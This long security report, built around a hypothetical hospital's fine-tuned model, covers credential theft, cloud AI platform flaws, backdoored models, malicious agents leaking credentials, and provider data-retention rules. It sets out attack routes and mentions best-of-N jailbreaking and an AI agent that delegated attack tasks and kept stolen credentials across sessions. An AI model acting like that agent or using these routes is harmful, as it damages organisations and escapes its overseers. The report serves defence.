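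| Invocation log | The full text of prompts and answers | Copying, sharing and other actions that do not involve a prompt | Off until the customer turns it on |

The management log is the best place to look for LLMjacking. According to Brucato and Clark, warning signs include calls to models that nobody in the company uses, and a single user listing resources across many Regions. Google and Mandiant advise companies to treat any unauthorised activation of LLM services as a critical incident. Alerts based on a single IP address are less reliable, because the Sysdig intruder used a tool that changed the address for every request.

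Narrow permissions make an intruder easier to spot. The letter-writing program never needs to list custom models or check whether logging is on. If someone uses its role to try either, AWS refuses the request, and the hospital can set an alert for the refusal. With a broad role, the same request would succeed and might look like routine administration.

The key-use log could reveal someone using the custom model under an unexpected role or creating a grant for an outside account. It is little help against a thief who uses the letter-writing program's own role, because the program uses the key every day. The hospital would then have to notice unusual timing or volume, such as hundreds of letters at three in the morning. A thief who sent a few prompts an hour during the working day might go unnoticed.

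Only the invocation log would show what that thief asked the model. Brucato and Clark recommend turning it on, and attackers evidently care whether it is on, since Sysdig has seen them check in earlier LLMjacking cases too. But the log would also contain the notes of every inpatient whose letter the model drafted. The Sysdig intruder took logs from both CloudTrail and CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service. A hospital that sent its invocation logs to CloudWatch could lose months of patients' notes to an intruder who never used the model.

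The hospital should still keep the log, but in a separate AWS account that the model's administrators cannot access. It should encrypt the log with its own key, let only the security team read it, and delete old entries as soon as its investigators and lawyers allow. An intruder who can change the logging settings could still redirect future entries, so the hospital also needs an alert for changes to those settings.

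### A containment drill

Suppose the hospital gets an alert that someone is using an administrator's access key to call a Claude model that no one at the hospital uses. A search finds the key in a public code repository. Before responding, the engineer on duty logs in under an emergency identity that no one can control with the administrator's key, and checks that the logs are safe in the separate account.

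1. **Disable the credential.** She deactivates the key, then looks for any users and keys that somebody has created since the first suspicious call. In the Sysdig case, disabling only the first key would have left the intruder with five other ways in.
2. **End live sessions.** If the thief has used the key to take on a role, that session can outlast the key. She attaches a denial of all actions to each role the thief has used. AWS checks permissions on every request, so the denial also stops sessions that are already open. If the letter-writing program uses one of those roles, it stops too, until she gives it a new one.
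3. **Block the model.** An organisation-wide rule denies everyone permission to send prompts to the discharge-letter model, including through Mantle. A thief with administrator's rights in this one account cannot override it. Doctors write their own letters for now.
4. **Revoke the grant.** This cuts Bedrock off from the stored weights, which should also stop new copies. A running deployment may keep answering, so she blocks the model first. She also revokes any other grant on the key that she cannot explain, but she does not delete the key, because that would destroy the model.
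5. **Look for copies and shares.** She searches CloudTrail in every Region for copy jobs, new shares and changes to the model's resource policy. She then lists the custom models in every account the hospital owns, withdraws unexpected shares and deletes unexpected copies.
6. **Remove what the thief built.** She restores altered Lambda code and shuts down unfamiliar machines. A script in the Sysdig case would have opened a public workspace on a rented machine, which the intruder could have used without any AWS credentials.

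The hospital should practise on a trial model, partly to learn whether it can restore a revoked grant without retraining, and it should time the drill. A thief working at the rate of the reseller who made 500,000 calls in eight hours could make about 20,000 calls while the engineer spent 20 minutes on these steps.

Limits already in place work faster. Google and Mandiant recommend spending caps, quotas for each model, and API keys that work only with named models. Brucato and Clark suggest an organisation-wide rule that allows only approved models, whatever permissions the caller has. With such a rule, the Claude calls in the drill would have failed without anyone having to respond.

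### When the weights have left

Step 5 has a good chance of working for a model that the hospital fine-tuned on Bedrock. AWS limits the downloading and sharing of such models, so a stolen copy would normally be in an account that the hospital can find and control.

An imported model is different because its original weights are in the hospital's own bucket. The engineer needs to know whether the thief downloaded them, and she can find out from CloudTrail only if the hospital has set it to record reads of individual files. Without that record, she has to assume that the thief has the weights.

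S3 decrypts a file for anyone with permission to read it and use its key, so the thief's copy is readable. The hospital can't disable that copy by changing the password, revoking the grant, deleting the key or training a replacement model. The thief can run the model on a private machine with no guardrail, spending cap or log, question it about patients indefinitely, and give copies to others.

A stolen adapter is just as hard to get back, and it may hold traces of the training letters even without its base model. A court let Microsoft seize Storm-2139's website, and a court might likewise order an identified thief to delete the files, but nobody could verify that he had deleted every copy. The hospital would have to treat the training letters as exposed and work out which patients to tell.

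## How have flaws in the platforms exposed customers' models?

An attacker who can't steal the hospital's credentials may be able to get credentials from the platform. Unit 42, the threat-research team at Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated this in three projects between 2024 and 2026 on Google's platform, formerly called Vertex AI. Each time, the researchers took over a service identity, an account the platform uses to act for a customer, and found that it could read much more than it needed to.

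For these cases, suppose the hospital group had built its discharge-letter model on Google's platform instead of Bedrock.

### ModeLeak: one job or model opens the rest

ModeLeak, published in November 2024, consisted of two flaws. An attacker could exploit the first with a single permission, `aiplatform.customJobs.create`, which lets someone start a custom training job. A data scientist might need this permission for everyday work.

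The permission is broader than it sounds, because a custom job runs whatever code its creator supplies. Google ran these jobs under a service agent with broad rights in the customer's project, which was safe only if nobody submitted hostile code. Palo Alto Networks submitted a job containing its own code, which could read, write and delete all the project's storage buckets and open every table in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service. A data scientist at the hospital who had no permission to open the payroll files could have read them this way, along with every discharge letter.

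A similar technique works on AWS if a data scientist can pass a powerful role to a training job. AWS customers can restrict which roles a data scientist may pass, whereas Google had attached its service agent by default.

In the researchers' scenario for the second flaw, an attacker publishes a poisoned model in a public collection, and an unsuspecting data scientist deploys it. A model on Google's platform can come with a software image, a package of the programs that run it. The researchers altered the image so that it gave them control of the environment where the model ran.

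That environment used a serving account with mostly read-only rights, which let it read the files of every model deployed from the same customer project. The researchers could copy all of these models, including those that other teams had deployed. They could also copy the adapters of fine-tuned language models directly from storage, even though users could not export them from Google's console.

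If a hospital deployed a poisoned model just to try it out, an attacker could therefore have stolen the hospital's discharge-letter adapter, even without permission to use the discharge-letter model.

Google fixed both flaws. Palo Alto Networks still advises companies to let very few people deploy models in a project that contains sensitive ones, to check every model before deploying it, and to keep testing separate from production. Google used a different serving area for each customer project, so a poisoned model in a test project should have been able to reach only other test models.

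In January 2026, *Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, 2026) described another problem with the service agent from the first flaw. The agent was attached to clusters running Ray, software that spreads AI work across many machines. Someone with only the read-only "Vertex AI Viewer" role could open a command line with full control of the cluster's main machine and take the service agent's access token. The token allowed them to read and write storage buckets and BigQuery data, but its limits stopped them from using the agent's power to issue credentials for other accounts. Google told Shparaga and Hasson that the service was "working as intended".

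### Double Agents: the default account behind an AI agent

In March 2026, Unit 42's *Double Agents* described what a malicious AI agent could do on Google's platform. The attacker first had to get the agent deployed, for example by disguising it as a useful tool, or take over one already running.

By default, Google ran deployed agents under an account called a service agent, which had read access to every storage bucket in the customer's project. An agent built for one task therefore had more access than a company might expect. Unit 42 deployed an agent with a tool that revealed the service agent's credentials whenever somebody used it. With those credentials, the researchers could read all the buckets. If the hospital had deployed an agent to book follow-up appointments, an attacker who took it over could have read the discharge letters and any model files in the project's buckets.

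The credentials also let the researchers download private Google software images containing the core of its agent service, which an attacker could study for further flaws. Google told them that the service agent could not alter the production images, so an attacker could not have used it to insert malicious code into other customers' agents. The credentials' scopes, which limit the Google services a token can be used with, included Gmail and Google Drive, but the account had no permission to read anything there by default.

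Shparaga and Hasson had already written about the same service agent in their January article. In their version of the attack, an employee with permission to update an existing agent could insert malicious code into one of its tools. They found that the service agent could also read users' chat sessions and agents' stored memories. In a hospital, those could contain patients' details even if the buckets did not.

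After hearing from Unit 42, Google revised its documentation to explain which accounts and resources the platform uses. It also advised customers to replace the default account with their own, which it calls "Bring Your Own Service Account". The hospital could give the appointment agent an account that can use only the appointment system.

Google has since added the option to give each agent its own identity, which Google Cloud's *Set up the environment* recommended in 2026. By default, this identity can write logs, call models and use only the agent's own sessions, memories and sandboxes. But Google Cloud still used the shared service agent unless customers chose otherwise, so a developer who kept the default could recreate the conditions that Unit 42 had exploited.

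The newer identities also make a stolen token less useful. According to Google Cloud's *将代理身份与 Agent Runtime 搭配使用*, the Chinese edition of its guide to these identities, a certificate ties each token to the environment where the agent is supposed to run. A thief could not use the token from a home computer. Malicious code inside the agent could presumably still use it there, so the hospital would need to keep the agent's permissions narrow.

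### Pickle in the Middle: an upload to the wrong bucket

ModeLeak and Double Agents both required an attacker to have some access to the victim's project or an unwitting employee's help. In *Pickle in the Middle*, written for Unit 42, Hadad (2026) described an attack that required neither. The attacker could work from their own Google Cloud project and needed to know only the victim's project ID, which outsiders can often look up.

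The flaw was in Google's software development kit (SDK) for Python, code that developers use to control the platform from their own programs. When a data scientist uploads a model, the SDK first puts the files in a temporary storage bucket. If she did not name a bucket, the SDK built the name from the project ID and region, so an outsider could predict it.

No two buckets in Google Cloud can have the same name. The SDK checked whether a bucket with the expected name existed, but not whether the customer owned it. An attacker who created that bucket first would receive the hospital's model. Security researchers call this "bucket squatting".

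The attack worked only if the default bucket did not already exist in that region, as was often the case for new projects, and the data scientist relied on the SDK's default instead of specifying another bucket.

The attacker would get a copy of the model as soon as the upload finished. Replacing it with a malicious version was harder, because the attacker had to do so before Google's platform read the file, about 2.5 seconds after the upload. In Hadad's test, an automated program detected the new file after 0.8 seconds and had replaced it after 1.4, about a second before Google read it.

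#### Why opening a model can run code

The attack is named after pickle, Python's built-in way of saving objects. Developers often use pickle or a related tool, Joblib, to save machine-learning models.

A trained model in a Python program may contain settings, labels and several connected parts as well as numbers. The pickle format stores instructions for putting these back together. The instructions can include function calls, and the format does not guarantee that the functions are harmless. Python follows the instructions while loading the file, so any malicious code runs before a program can check whether it has received a proper model.

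The Safetensors format, which Bedrock requires for imported models, avoids this problem. But it would not have stopped ModeLeak, because the malicious code was in the software image that came with the model. A company that imports a complete model package has to check all of it, not just the weights.

#### What the attacker could reach, and how Google fixed it

When the victim deployed the replaced model, Hadad's code ran on Google's serving infrastructure and sent out an access token. The token belonged to a serving account with the same name as the one in ModeLeak's second flaw. In a test environment, Hadad could use the token to read the files of other models deployed from the same project, including one complete model with its trained weights. Hadad could also list the names of the victim's BigQuery tables and see who had access to the datasets.

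Palo Alto Networks described ModeLeak as fixed in November 2024, but about 16 months later an account of this kind could still read other deployments' models. Google may have closed the route the first researchers used without restricting the account's permissions enough.

Hadad reported the new flaw on 5 March 2026, and Google gave it the highest severity rating within a week. He had confirmed it in SDK versions 1.139.0 and 1.140.0, the latest when he ran his tests. Google released two fixes:

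- Version 1.144.0, on 31 March, added a random string to the bucket's name, so an attacker could no longer predict it.
- Version 1.148.0, on 15 April, checked that the bucket belonged to the customer.

The SDK runs on the hospital's own computers, so the hospital has to install these fixes itself. The Hacker News (2026) advises customers to check everywhere they use the SDK, including data scientists' notebooks (documents that combine code and results) and automated training jobs. Customers should also specify a bucket they control. Both fixes change how the SDK chooses a bucket but do not limit what the serving account can read.

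Google had recently dealt with the same mistake elsewhere. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* lists a bucket-squatting flaw in Vertex AI Experiments, fixed in version 1.133.0, that could have let an outsider steal or poison models. Google published the bulletin on 20 February 2026, two weeks before Hadad reported the flaw in the upload code. Google might have found that flaw by searching for other predictable bucket names.

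### Similar flaws at Microsoft and AWS

Researchers have found problems at Microsoft and AWS comparable to those at Google. Because researchers choose which products to examine, three projects by one team do not show that Google's platform is less secure than its rivals.

#### Abandoned model names

In 2025, Unit 42 used the same method to get malicious models onto Google's platform and Azure AI Foundry, since renamed Microsoft Foundry. Both platforms offered models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share them. Hugging Face identifies a model by its author's name and the model's name, and when an author deletes their account, someone else can register the author's name.

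Unit 42 found models in both catalogues whose authors had deleted their accounts. For each platform, the researchers registered one of the deleted account names, uploaded a backdoored model under the original model's name and deployed it from the catalogue. In both cases, they gained access to the environment serving the model. On Google's platform, this was a container with limited access. On Azure, they gained the serving endpoint's permissions, which gave them a foothold in the customer's cloud.

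The poisoned model in ModeLeak could have reached a careful company in this way, if a data scientist had picked a model marked as verified in Google's own catalogue. Google now checks daily for models whose authors have disappeared and blocks their deployment. Customers can protect themselves by specifying the exact version they have inspected, or by deploying only their own checked copy.

#### Azure Machine Learning

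Orca Security found that Azure Machine Learning, Microsoft's more general service for building models, had a problem similar to ModeLeak's first flaw. The service ran scheduled jobs using scripts kept in a connected storage account. An attacker who could read and write files in that account, but had no other permissions, could change a script so that the next job ran malicious code under a more powerful identity.

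A default setting called single sign-on let the code act as the person who had created the computing machine. In Orca's test, that person owned the whole Azure subscription, so the attacker became an owner too. In a hospital, such an attacker could then have given themselves access to any model or training file in the subscription.

Microsoft told Orca this was intended, because it treats access to the storage account as equivalent to access to the machine. It still changed the service to run jobs from a saved copy of the code, so later changes to the stored script no longer affect scheduled jobs. It also promised to turn off single sign-on by default in a future version.

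NetSPI's *Hijacking Azure Machine Learning Notebooks (via Storage Accounts)* describes how a user with the "Reader" role could obtain the keys to the storage account and insert code into colleagues' notebooks. The code would run the next time a colleague or a scheduled job ran the notebook. Microsoft fixed the flaw that gave these users the keys, but NetSPI warns that anyone with permission to change the notebook files can still insert code. The hospital should therefore treat write access to that storage as permission to run programs.

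Much less is public about a flaw in Foundry itself. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-35435 Azure AI Foundry Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability*, an advisory from May 2026, describes an access control failure that an attacker could exploit over the network without logging in. Microsoft rated the possible loss of confidentiality as high and said it had fully fixed the problem, but did not specify what data an attacker could have read. Outsiders would have no way of knowing if a flaw like this was more serious than any of Unit 42's findings, which is another reason not to rank providers by the number of published demonstrations.

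#### AWS's AgentCore toolkit

AWS offers a starter toolkit for deploying agents on Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running them. Unit 42 found that the toolkit automatically created a role with access to resources throughout the customer's AWS account. An attacker who took over one agent could:

- download the software image of any other agent, and of unrelated programs in the same image registry;
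- read or alter other agents' memories;
- run other agents, including those with more access;
- run code in tools that had their own, possibly stronger, roles.

An attacker needed another agent's memory ID to read its memories. Unit 42 found such an ID inside that agent's software image. The same role could download the image and read the memories, so an attacker with that role could get the ID and use it.

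The role would not have let an attacker download the weights of the hospital's Bedrock model. But if the hospital had packaged its own model in a software image, the attacker could have taken the weights along with the image.

Unit 42 reported the problem in November 2025. AWS added a warning to its documentation that the default roles were for development and testing, and told Unit 42 that these roles "should never be used in a production system". AWS left customers to supply a narrower role, as Google did after Double Agents. A team that put its prototype into production without replacing the default role would still have the problem.

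### Breaking out into another customer's data

Most of these attacks exposed one customer's data to someone who already had some access to that customer's cloud. Cloud platforms also have to keep unrelated customers apart, and a failure to do so could expose the hospital through no action of its own.

Wiz's *NVIDIAScape*, published in July 2025, described a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which connects containers to graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large AI models. Hosting companies sometimes put several customers' containers on one GPU machine, and the toolkit needs extensive rights on that machine to connect them. One of its helper programs accepted settings from the customer's container, which a malicious customer could use to make the helper run their own code with full control of the machine.

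A flaw in NVIDIA's toolkit, affecting versions up to 1.17.7, could let an attacker steal or alter the data and models of every other customer on the same machine. The attack needed only a three-line configuration file. NVIDIA rated the flaw's severity 9.0 out of 10 and published its bulletin on 15 July 2025, two months after Wiz reported it.

The hospital's own permissions and passwords could not have prevented such an attack, because the attacker would have been another paying customer. Wiz argues that containers alone are too weak to separate customers and that hosts should add a stronger barrier, such as a separate virtual machine for each customer. The hospital should ask whether a specialist GPU host does this before choosing it. Customers who import models into Bedrock upload weights, not containers, so a malicious customer would have had no obvious way to try this attack there.

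Wiz demonstrated NVIDIAScape on a test system, not on a named cloud service. But it had previously used similar flaws to reach customer data at two hosting companies, Replicate and DigitalOcean.

Isolation can also fail in the software that checks requests. Expert Insights' *Microsoft Researcher Reveals How Three Chained Azure Flaws Enabled Cross-Tenant Identity Takeover* describes how capitalising one letter of a request bypassed a check in Azure. Anyone with an Azure account could then obtain a token for another customer's managed identity and use it to reach that customer's storage and key vaults. Microsoft has fixed the flaws. If the hospital had allowed such an identity to use its encryption key, an attacker might have been able to use the key too.

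### Which controls would have stopped the attacks

Encryption at rest would have stopped none of the attacks in the table. Some attackers used an identity that could already read the files, and others inserted malicious code or took over a machine where the model was running.

| Attack | Control that would have stopped or contained it | Why encryption at rest would not |
|---|---|---|
| ModeLeak, training job | A service account limited to the job's own data | Google decrypted files for the service agent, which had permission to read them |
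| ModeLeak, poisoned model | Checking the model first, or a serving account limited to one model | The serving account could read the models in usable form |
| Double Agents | A separate account with only the permissions the agent needs | The default account had permission to read the buckets |
| Pickle in the Middle | Naming a bucket the customer owns, or checking who owns the default one | The SDK sent the model to a bucket whose encryption the attacker controlled |
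| AgentCore toolkit | A role limited to one agent's resources | The role had permission to download the images and read the memories |
| Azure Machine Learning | Restricting who can change stored scripts | Azure would encrypt a malicious script and later decrypt it to run it |
| NVIDIAScape | Updated software and a separate virtual machine for each customer | The machine has to decrypt a model to run it |

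A customer-managed key might have helped if the hospital had denied the compromised identity access to it. But an identity that has to load models or read training files can't do so without the key. A separate key for each project would limit the damage only if each project also had its own service identity.

Network controls could have interrupted some of the attacks partway. A service perimeter might have blocked the upload in Pickle in the Middle if the data scientist was working from a network inside it, because the attacker's bucket would have been outside. Blocking outbound traffic from the serving machines could have stopped the malicious model from sending its token to an outside address. Neither control would have corrected the account's excessive rights.

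The hospital can put many of these defences in place itself. It can give jobs and agents accounts with narrow permissions, name its own buckets, update its SDKs and test unfamiliar models in a separate project. But it depends on the provider to fix flaws in the permissions of an account in a Google-owned project or in the software on a shared GPU machine, because it cannot change either.

### Has anyone used these flaws in a real attack?

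There is no public evidence that criminals have stolen a customer's model through any of these flaws. Unit 42 told The Hacker News that it had seen no real attacks using Pickle in the Middle. The US cybersecurity agency CISA lists exploitation of the earlier bucket-squatting flaw as "none", in an assessment shown in the public vulnerability database GCVE (2026). Microsoft marked its Foundry flaw as not exploited. The other findings come from researchers who attacked their own test systems and reported no victims.

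Most of this research comes from companies that sell security products, so they benefit when customers worry about such flaws. The demonstrations are still credible because Google, Microsoft, AWS and NVIDIA responded with fixes or new warnings. These demonstrations show what an attacker could have done under the stated conditions, but not how many customers met those conditions.

The lack of known victims is only partly reassuring. In Pickle in the Middle, the hospital's upload would have appeared to succeed, and the best evidence of the theft would have been in the attacker's project. Customers can check old uploads by finding the name of the bucket that received each one and confirming who owned it.

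Known thefts have usually started with stolen credentials, as in the Fireworks AI breach, so the hospital should address that risk first. But flaws in platform software are becoming easier to find. Hadad used a large language model to search Google's SDK for suspicious patterns and says such analysis once took days but is now much faster. Attackers can use the same method, which gives customers less time to install a fix.

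## Can the cloud provider or the model's developer see customer data?

The cloud provider's engineers already work on the systems that hold customer data, whereas an outsider has to find a flaw or steal a password to reach it. If the hospital group keeps its model on Bedrock, its letters, weights and prompts are all readable on AWS's machines at some point.

Until June 2026, AWS said that Bedrock did not store prompts and answers or share them with the companies that supplied its models (AWS re:Post, *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*). Since then, whether Bedrock stores or shares this data has depended on the model.

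### Promises, logs and technical barriers

A provider can promise in a contract not to look at customers' data. AWS, for example, commits in its customer agreement to prevent its staff from accessing data for unauthorised purposes. Zero data retention, under which a provider does not store prompts and answers after serving a request, is often a contractual promise too. Anthropic's zero-retention agreements let it store data when it needs to obey the law or combat misuse, and it keeps the results of its safety classifiers, which are programs that flag harmful content. A customer can sue a provider that breaks its promise, but a contract does not technically prevent an employee from reading the data.

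A provider can also limit staff access to exceptional cases, and approve and record each one. AWS gives its engineers access only to the systems they need, for as long as they need them. It traces each action to a named person and requires several people to approve sensitive operations. The records of these actions are mainly for AWS's security team, but customers can see in CloudTrail when AWS support staff use their special roles, and can disable those roles.

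Google's Access Transparency gives customers a log of what Google's staff did with their content and why, so customers can detect improper access only afterwards. A companion service, Access Approval, can prevent it by letting customers approve access first. Microsoft's Customer Lockbox similarly lets a customer accept or reject an engineer's request to see data, usually during a support case. The hospital would need to check that the tool covers the service that trains or runs its model.

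Zero operator access is a design that gives the provider's staff no technical means to read customer data, so there is no access to approve or log. AWS says it built several core services this way, including KMS, Lambda and EC2, its service for renting virtual machines.

### How Mantle shuts out AWS's staff

In December 2025, AWS extended the design to Mantle, the engine behind Bedrock's newer endpoint. AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* describes three main barriers:

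- **No remote login.** AWS does not install any of the usual tools for opening a command line on a distant machine. Its staff manage Mantle through automated systems and a limited set of commands.
- **Signed software.** Mantle accepts an update to its inference software only after checking a signature that shows AWS approved the code.
- **Attested machines.** The machines that handle weights and prompts produce signed evidence of the software they are running.

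Each barrier covers a gap in the others. An engineer who can't log in might still try to install an update that copies every prompt, but the signature check should block it. Attestation should expose any machine running unapproved software. AWS itself could still approve harmful code, by mistake or on purpose. Customers can use the same kind of attestation for their own EC2 machines, but AWS doesn't describe a way for them to check Mantle's.

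AWS modelled Mantle on Nitro, the system of hardware and software beneath EC2. According to AWS, even its most privileged staff can maintain a Nitro machine only through commands that never expose customer data. AWS commissioned the security consultancy NCC Group to review Nitro's design, and the resulting report, published in 2023, found no gaps that would undermine AWS's claims. The review covered only the design, and it was published more than two years before AWS described Mantle. AWS cites no outside review of Mantle, so customers have to take its word that the barriers work as described.

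It's also unclear how much of this applies to the hospital's letters, because its program sends prompts through the older `bedrock-runtime` endpoint and AWS's detailed account is about Mantle. In November 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* said Bedrock as a whole had zero operator access, "subject to" exceptions for certain models and for images of child sexual abuse, but did not explain how the older endpoint achieves this. The hospital should ask AWS whether the design covers `bedrock-runtime`, custom models and training jobs.

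### Forward access sessions

Access by AWS's services is a concern as well as access by its staff, because the services act on customers' data automatically. When a data scientist opens an encrypted discharge letter in S3, S3 has to use the hospital's key on her behalf. A forward access session carries cryptographic proof that she authorised the operation. AWS says its services cannot use a customer's key without such authorisation, and that no "super-user key" lets one service open a customer's resources in another. CloudTrail records these operations.

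Requiring proof of a request protects the hospital from an AWS service that tries to open a letter that nobody has asked it to open. It does not protect against a thief who has the data scientist's credentials, because the thief's request also produces valid proof. Bedrock's grant on a custom model works differently, because it lets Bedrock load the weights later without a new request from the person who created the model.

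### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, for approved partners. Anthropic required all prompts and answers to be stored for 30 days on every platform that offered the models. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that Anthropic staff cannot read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in particular cases, such as when an automated system has flagged possible harm, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

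On Bedrock, customers had to choose the `provider_data_share` setting before using either model. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) pointed out that the models accepted no other setting, whereas data sent to every earlier Bedrock model had stayed inside AWS. On Foundry, customers with zero data retention had to create a separate Azure subscription to use the new models.

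The rule also showed that a contractual promise about existing models is a poor guide to the terms for the next model. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* noted that the rule overrode earlier zero-retention agreements. Customers could keep the old terms only by staying on older models.

### Who holds the Bedrock traffic?

AWS and Anthropic gave different answers in June, and AWS later changed its own.

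| Date in 2026 | Who said it | Where the traffic goes | Who may review it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | AWS, at the launch of Fable 5 | To Anthropic, outside AWS's "data and security boundary" | Human reviewers, as Anthropic requires |
| June | Anthropic | Stays in AWS | Anthropic's approved reviewers |
| 16 June | AWS's *Data retention* | To Anthropic, for up to 30 days | Not stated |
| 1 September | AWS, at the launch of Fable 5.1 | Stays in AWS for up to 30 days | Amazon's staff |
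| 4 November | AWS | Stays in AWS for up to 30 days | AWS's staff, for flagged traffic |
| 23 November | AWS | Stays in AWS for up to 30 days | AWS's staff, possibly for any request |

The security research firm Securosis suggested in June that both early accounts could be true if AWS stored the data and Anthropic's reviewers read it there. Neither company had confirmed this in writing. By late November, AWS was calling `provider_data_share` a legacy setting and saying that Bedrock "does not share your content with model providers today". That statement covers only current practice, so a company that used Fable 5 on Bedrock between June and September should ask AWS where its prompts went.

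Customers who chose the old setting can still use the models without changing it. They would do better to switch to its replacement, `aws_review`, because the old setting still permits AWS to share data if it ever resumes doing so.

AWS's documentation changed in smaller ways too. In its example for Claude Opus 4.8, AWS retained the model's traffic in the June version but retained nothing in the November version. In both versions, AWS said there had been no change for Claude models released before Fable 5. A hospital that relies on such a page for a compliance decision should save a dated copy.

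### Why Anthropic wants to keep prompts

Anthropic argues that it can't recognise some serious misuse from a single request. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. The attack is recognisable when those requests are viewed together, though any one of them may look like an odd question. Use of stolen credentials is hard to detect for the same reason, because a thief's requests may look ordinary one at a time.

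Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that an attacker can spread the work over several sessions and accounts. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's September threat report. In an operation against about 50 organisations, an AI agent assigned attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

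Anthropic expected the rule to cost it business. In a risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, the company predicted that the rule would be unpopular but called it essential. OpenAI had a commercial reason to disagree, but it accepted much of the argument. Its head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or security tools in another. Either conversation could be innocent, but together they might suggest a planned attack.

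There is good evidence that a monitoring system needs to compare requests over time, but the evidence for Anthropic's 30-day rule is weaker. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that Anthropic never explained why it needed 30 days. An attacker who knew the limit could also spread requests over a longer period.

### What regulated firms and Securosis objected to

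Many banks, hospitals and law firms accepted the security argument but still couldn't use the models. If they let Anthropic hold their data, they would have to notify their customers, rewrite contracts and meet internal rules on storage. Some were also bound by rules on who could read certain documents, such as privileged legal advice or reports on drug safety. Anthropic's reviewers lacked the necessary training and clearance, which the organisations' own reviewers had.

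Securosis objected more strongly, arguing that companies had chosen Bedrock because AWS stood between them and the model developers, and that AWS had given up this neutrality to offer Fable 5 on launch day. AWS published instructions for turning on data sharing before it published the rule administrators could use to forbid it. Anyone with the right permission could therefore change the setting for a whole account before the security team had heard of it.

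The complaint about neutrality became much weaker in September, when AWS moved the review inside its own boundary. But AWS staff may still read some prompts, which is awkward for customers who chose Bedrock for zero operator access. The complaint about the lack of warning still applies.

The hospital can now block retention by setting its accounts to `none`. Bedrock then refuses requests to any model that requires storage. An organisation-wide rule can stop anyone from changing this setting, but it must cover both the `bedrock` and `bedrock-mantle` versions of `PutAccountDataRetention`, and the Mantle permissions for creating and changing projects.

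The rule alone isn't enough because new accounts start on `inherit`, which uses each model's own setting. AWS re:Post's *Automate Bedrock Zero Data Retention Across All Accounts in Your Organization* warns that administrators must also set `none` in each account. By November, they had to do this separately in each Region.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's alternatives

OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing on 19 August 2026. This monitoring system looks for patterns across related requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes two ways to store the content. It can stay on infrastructure that the customer controls, or OpenAI can store it encrypted with a key that the customer controls, though this second option was still in development in August. If the system finds a risk, OpenAI receives the type of activity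 and its severity, while the customer receives the full alert and can share the content with OpenAI to appeal. OpenAI still keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, because US law requires it to report them.

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 1 September, after working on the design with more than 100 customers. A request goes through the following steps:

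1. The platform transfers the prompt and answer to storage in the customer's own cloud account, where the customer can set the key, the access rules and the audit log. According to Pogorelec, neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer.
2. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic. They look for signs of stolen credentials, attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and agents acting beyond their users' intentions.
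3. If they find a suspicious pattern, they create a "Safety Case", an alert that contains no prompts or answers.
4. The customer's security team reads the flagged conversations and reports back to Anthropic, according to Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*.

On Bedrock and Google's platform, the cloud provider runs the monitoring and the data stays in the provider's environment. Anthropic charges nothing for the system, but customers pay their cloud provider for storage and data transfers. They also need staff to handle the alerts, which could cost a hospital with a small security team more than the storage and transfers.

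Both designs weaken the case for letting the developer hold the data. They support Anthropic's claim that someone has to store it, but the customer can do that. The customer would then have another collection of sensitive records to protect. Thirty days of patients' notes in the hospital's own bucket would be as attractive to a thief as the invocation log, and would need the same separate account and narrow access.

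The monitoring software has to decrypt the records, whoever holds the key, so the protection depends on who can change that software or log in to the machines running it. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that OpenAI had not published the technical details. Anthropic's advisers included eight members of a group to which the security chiefs of the largest US banks belong. Their approval is evidence that the design meets banks' needs, but because they helped to shape it, their approval is not an independent test of the finished system.

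### What had shipped by December 2026

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards had been in public beta since 23 November, for eligible organisations only. It worked with Bedrock, Google Cloud and Anthropic's own platform, including the version sold through AWS. Support for Foundry was still to come.

Eligible customers could also use Fable models with zero data retention while they waited. On Bedrock, AWS allowed this only for internal use and only until 31 December 2026, after which it planned to store all their Fable traffic for up to 30 days. If an eligible hospital had not set up the new system by then, AWS could be storing its prompts in January, so the hospital should confirm the date with AWS.

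OpenAI was testing Private Safety Processing with early customers in August, and planned to start a wider rollout and publish a white paper in September. It is unclear whether either had happened by December. For OpenAI's models on Bedrock, AWS had a separate arrangement in November. It automatically analysed traffic that classifiers had flagged and stored it for up to 30 days, but eligible customers could ask for zero retention.

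### Do these rules apply to fine-tuned models?

They probably don't apply to the hospital's discharge-letter model, but neither AWS nor Anthropic says so directly. Anthropic's *Covered Models* limits the 30-day rule to the models on its list. In late November, that list contained only versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of Fable and Mythos, and none of them was on Bedrock's lists of models that customers could fine-tune.

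AWS's exception for OpenAI's models also leaves out four open-weight models, including gpt-oss-20b, the only one of OpenAI's models that Bedrock customers could adapt. As of November 2026, therefore, AWS had named no retention requirement for any base model on Bedrock's customisation lists. But AWS's rules cover base models and don't mention custom versions, so the hospital should ask AWS to confirm in writing whether any retention requirement applies to its custom model.

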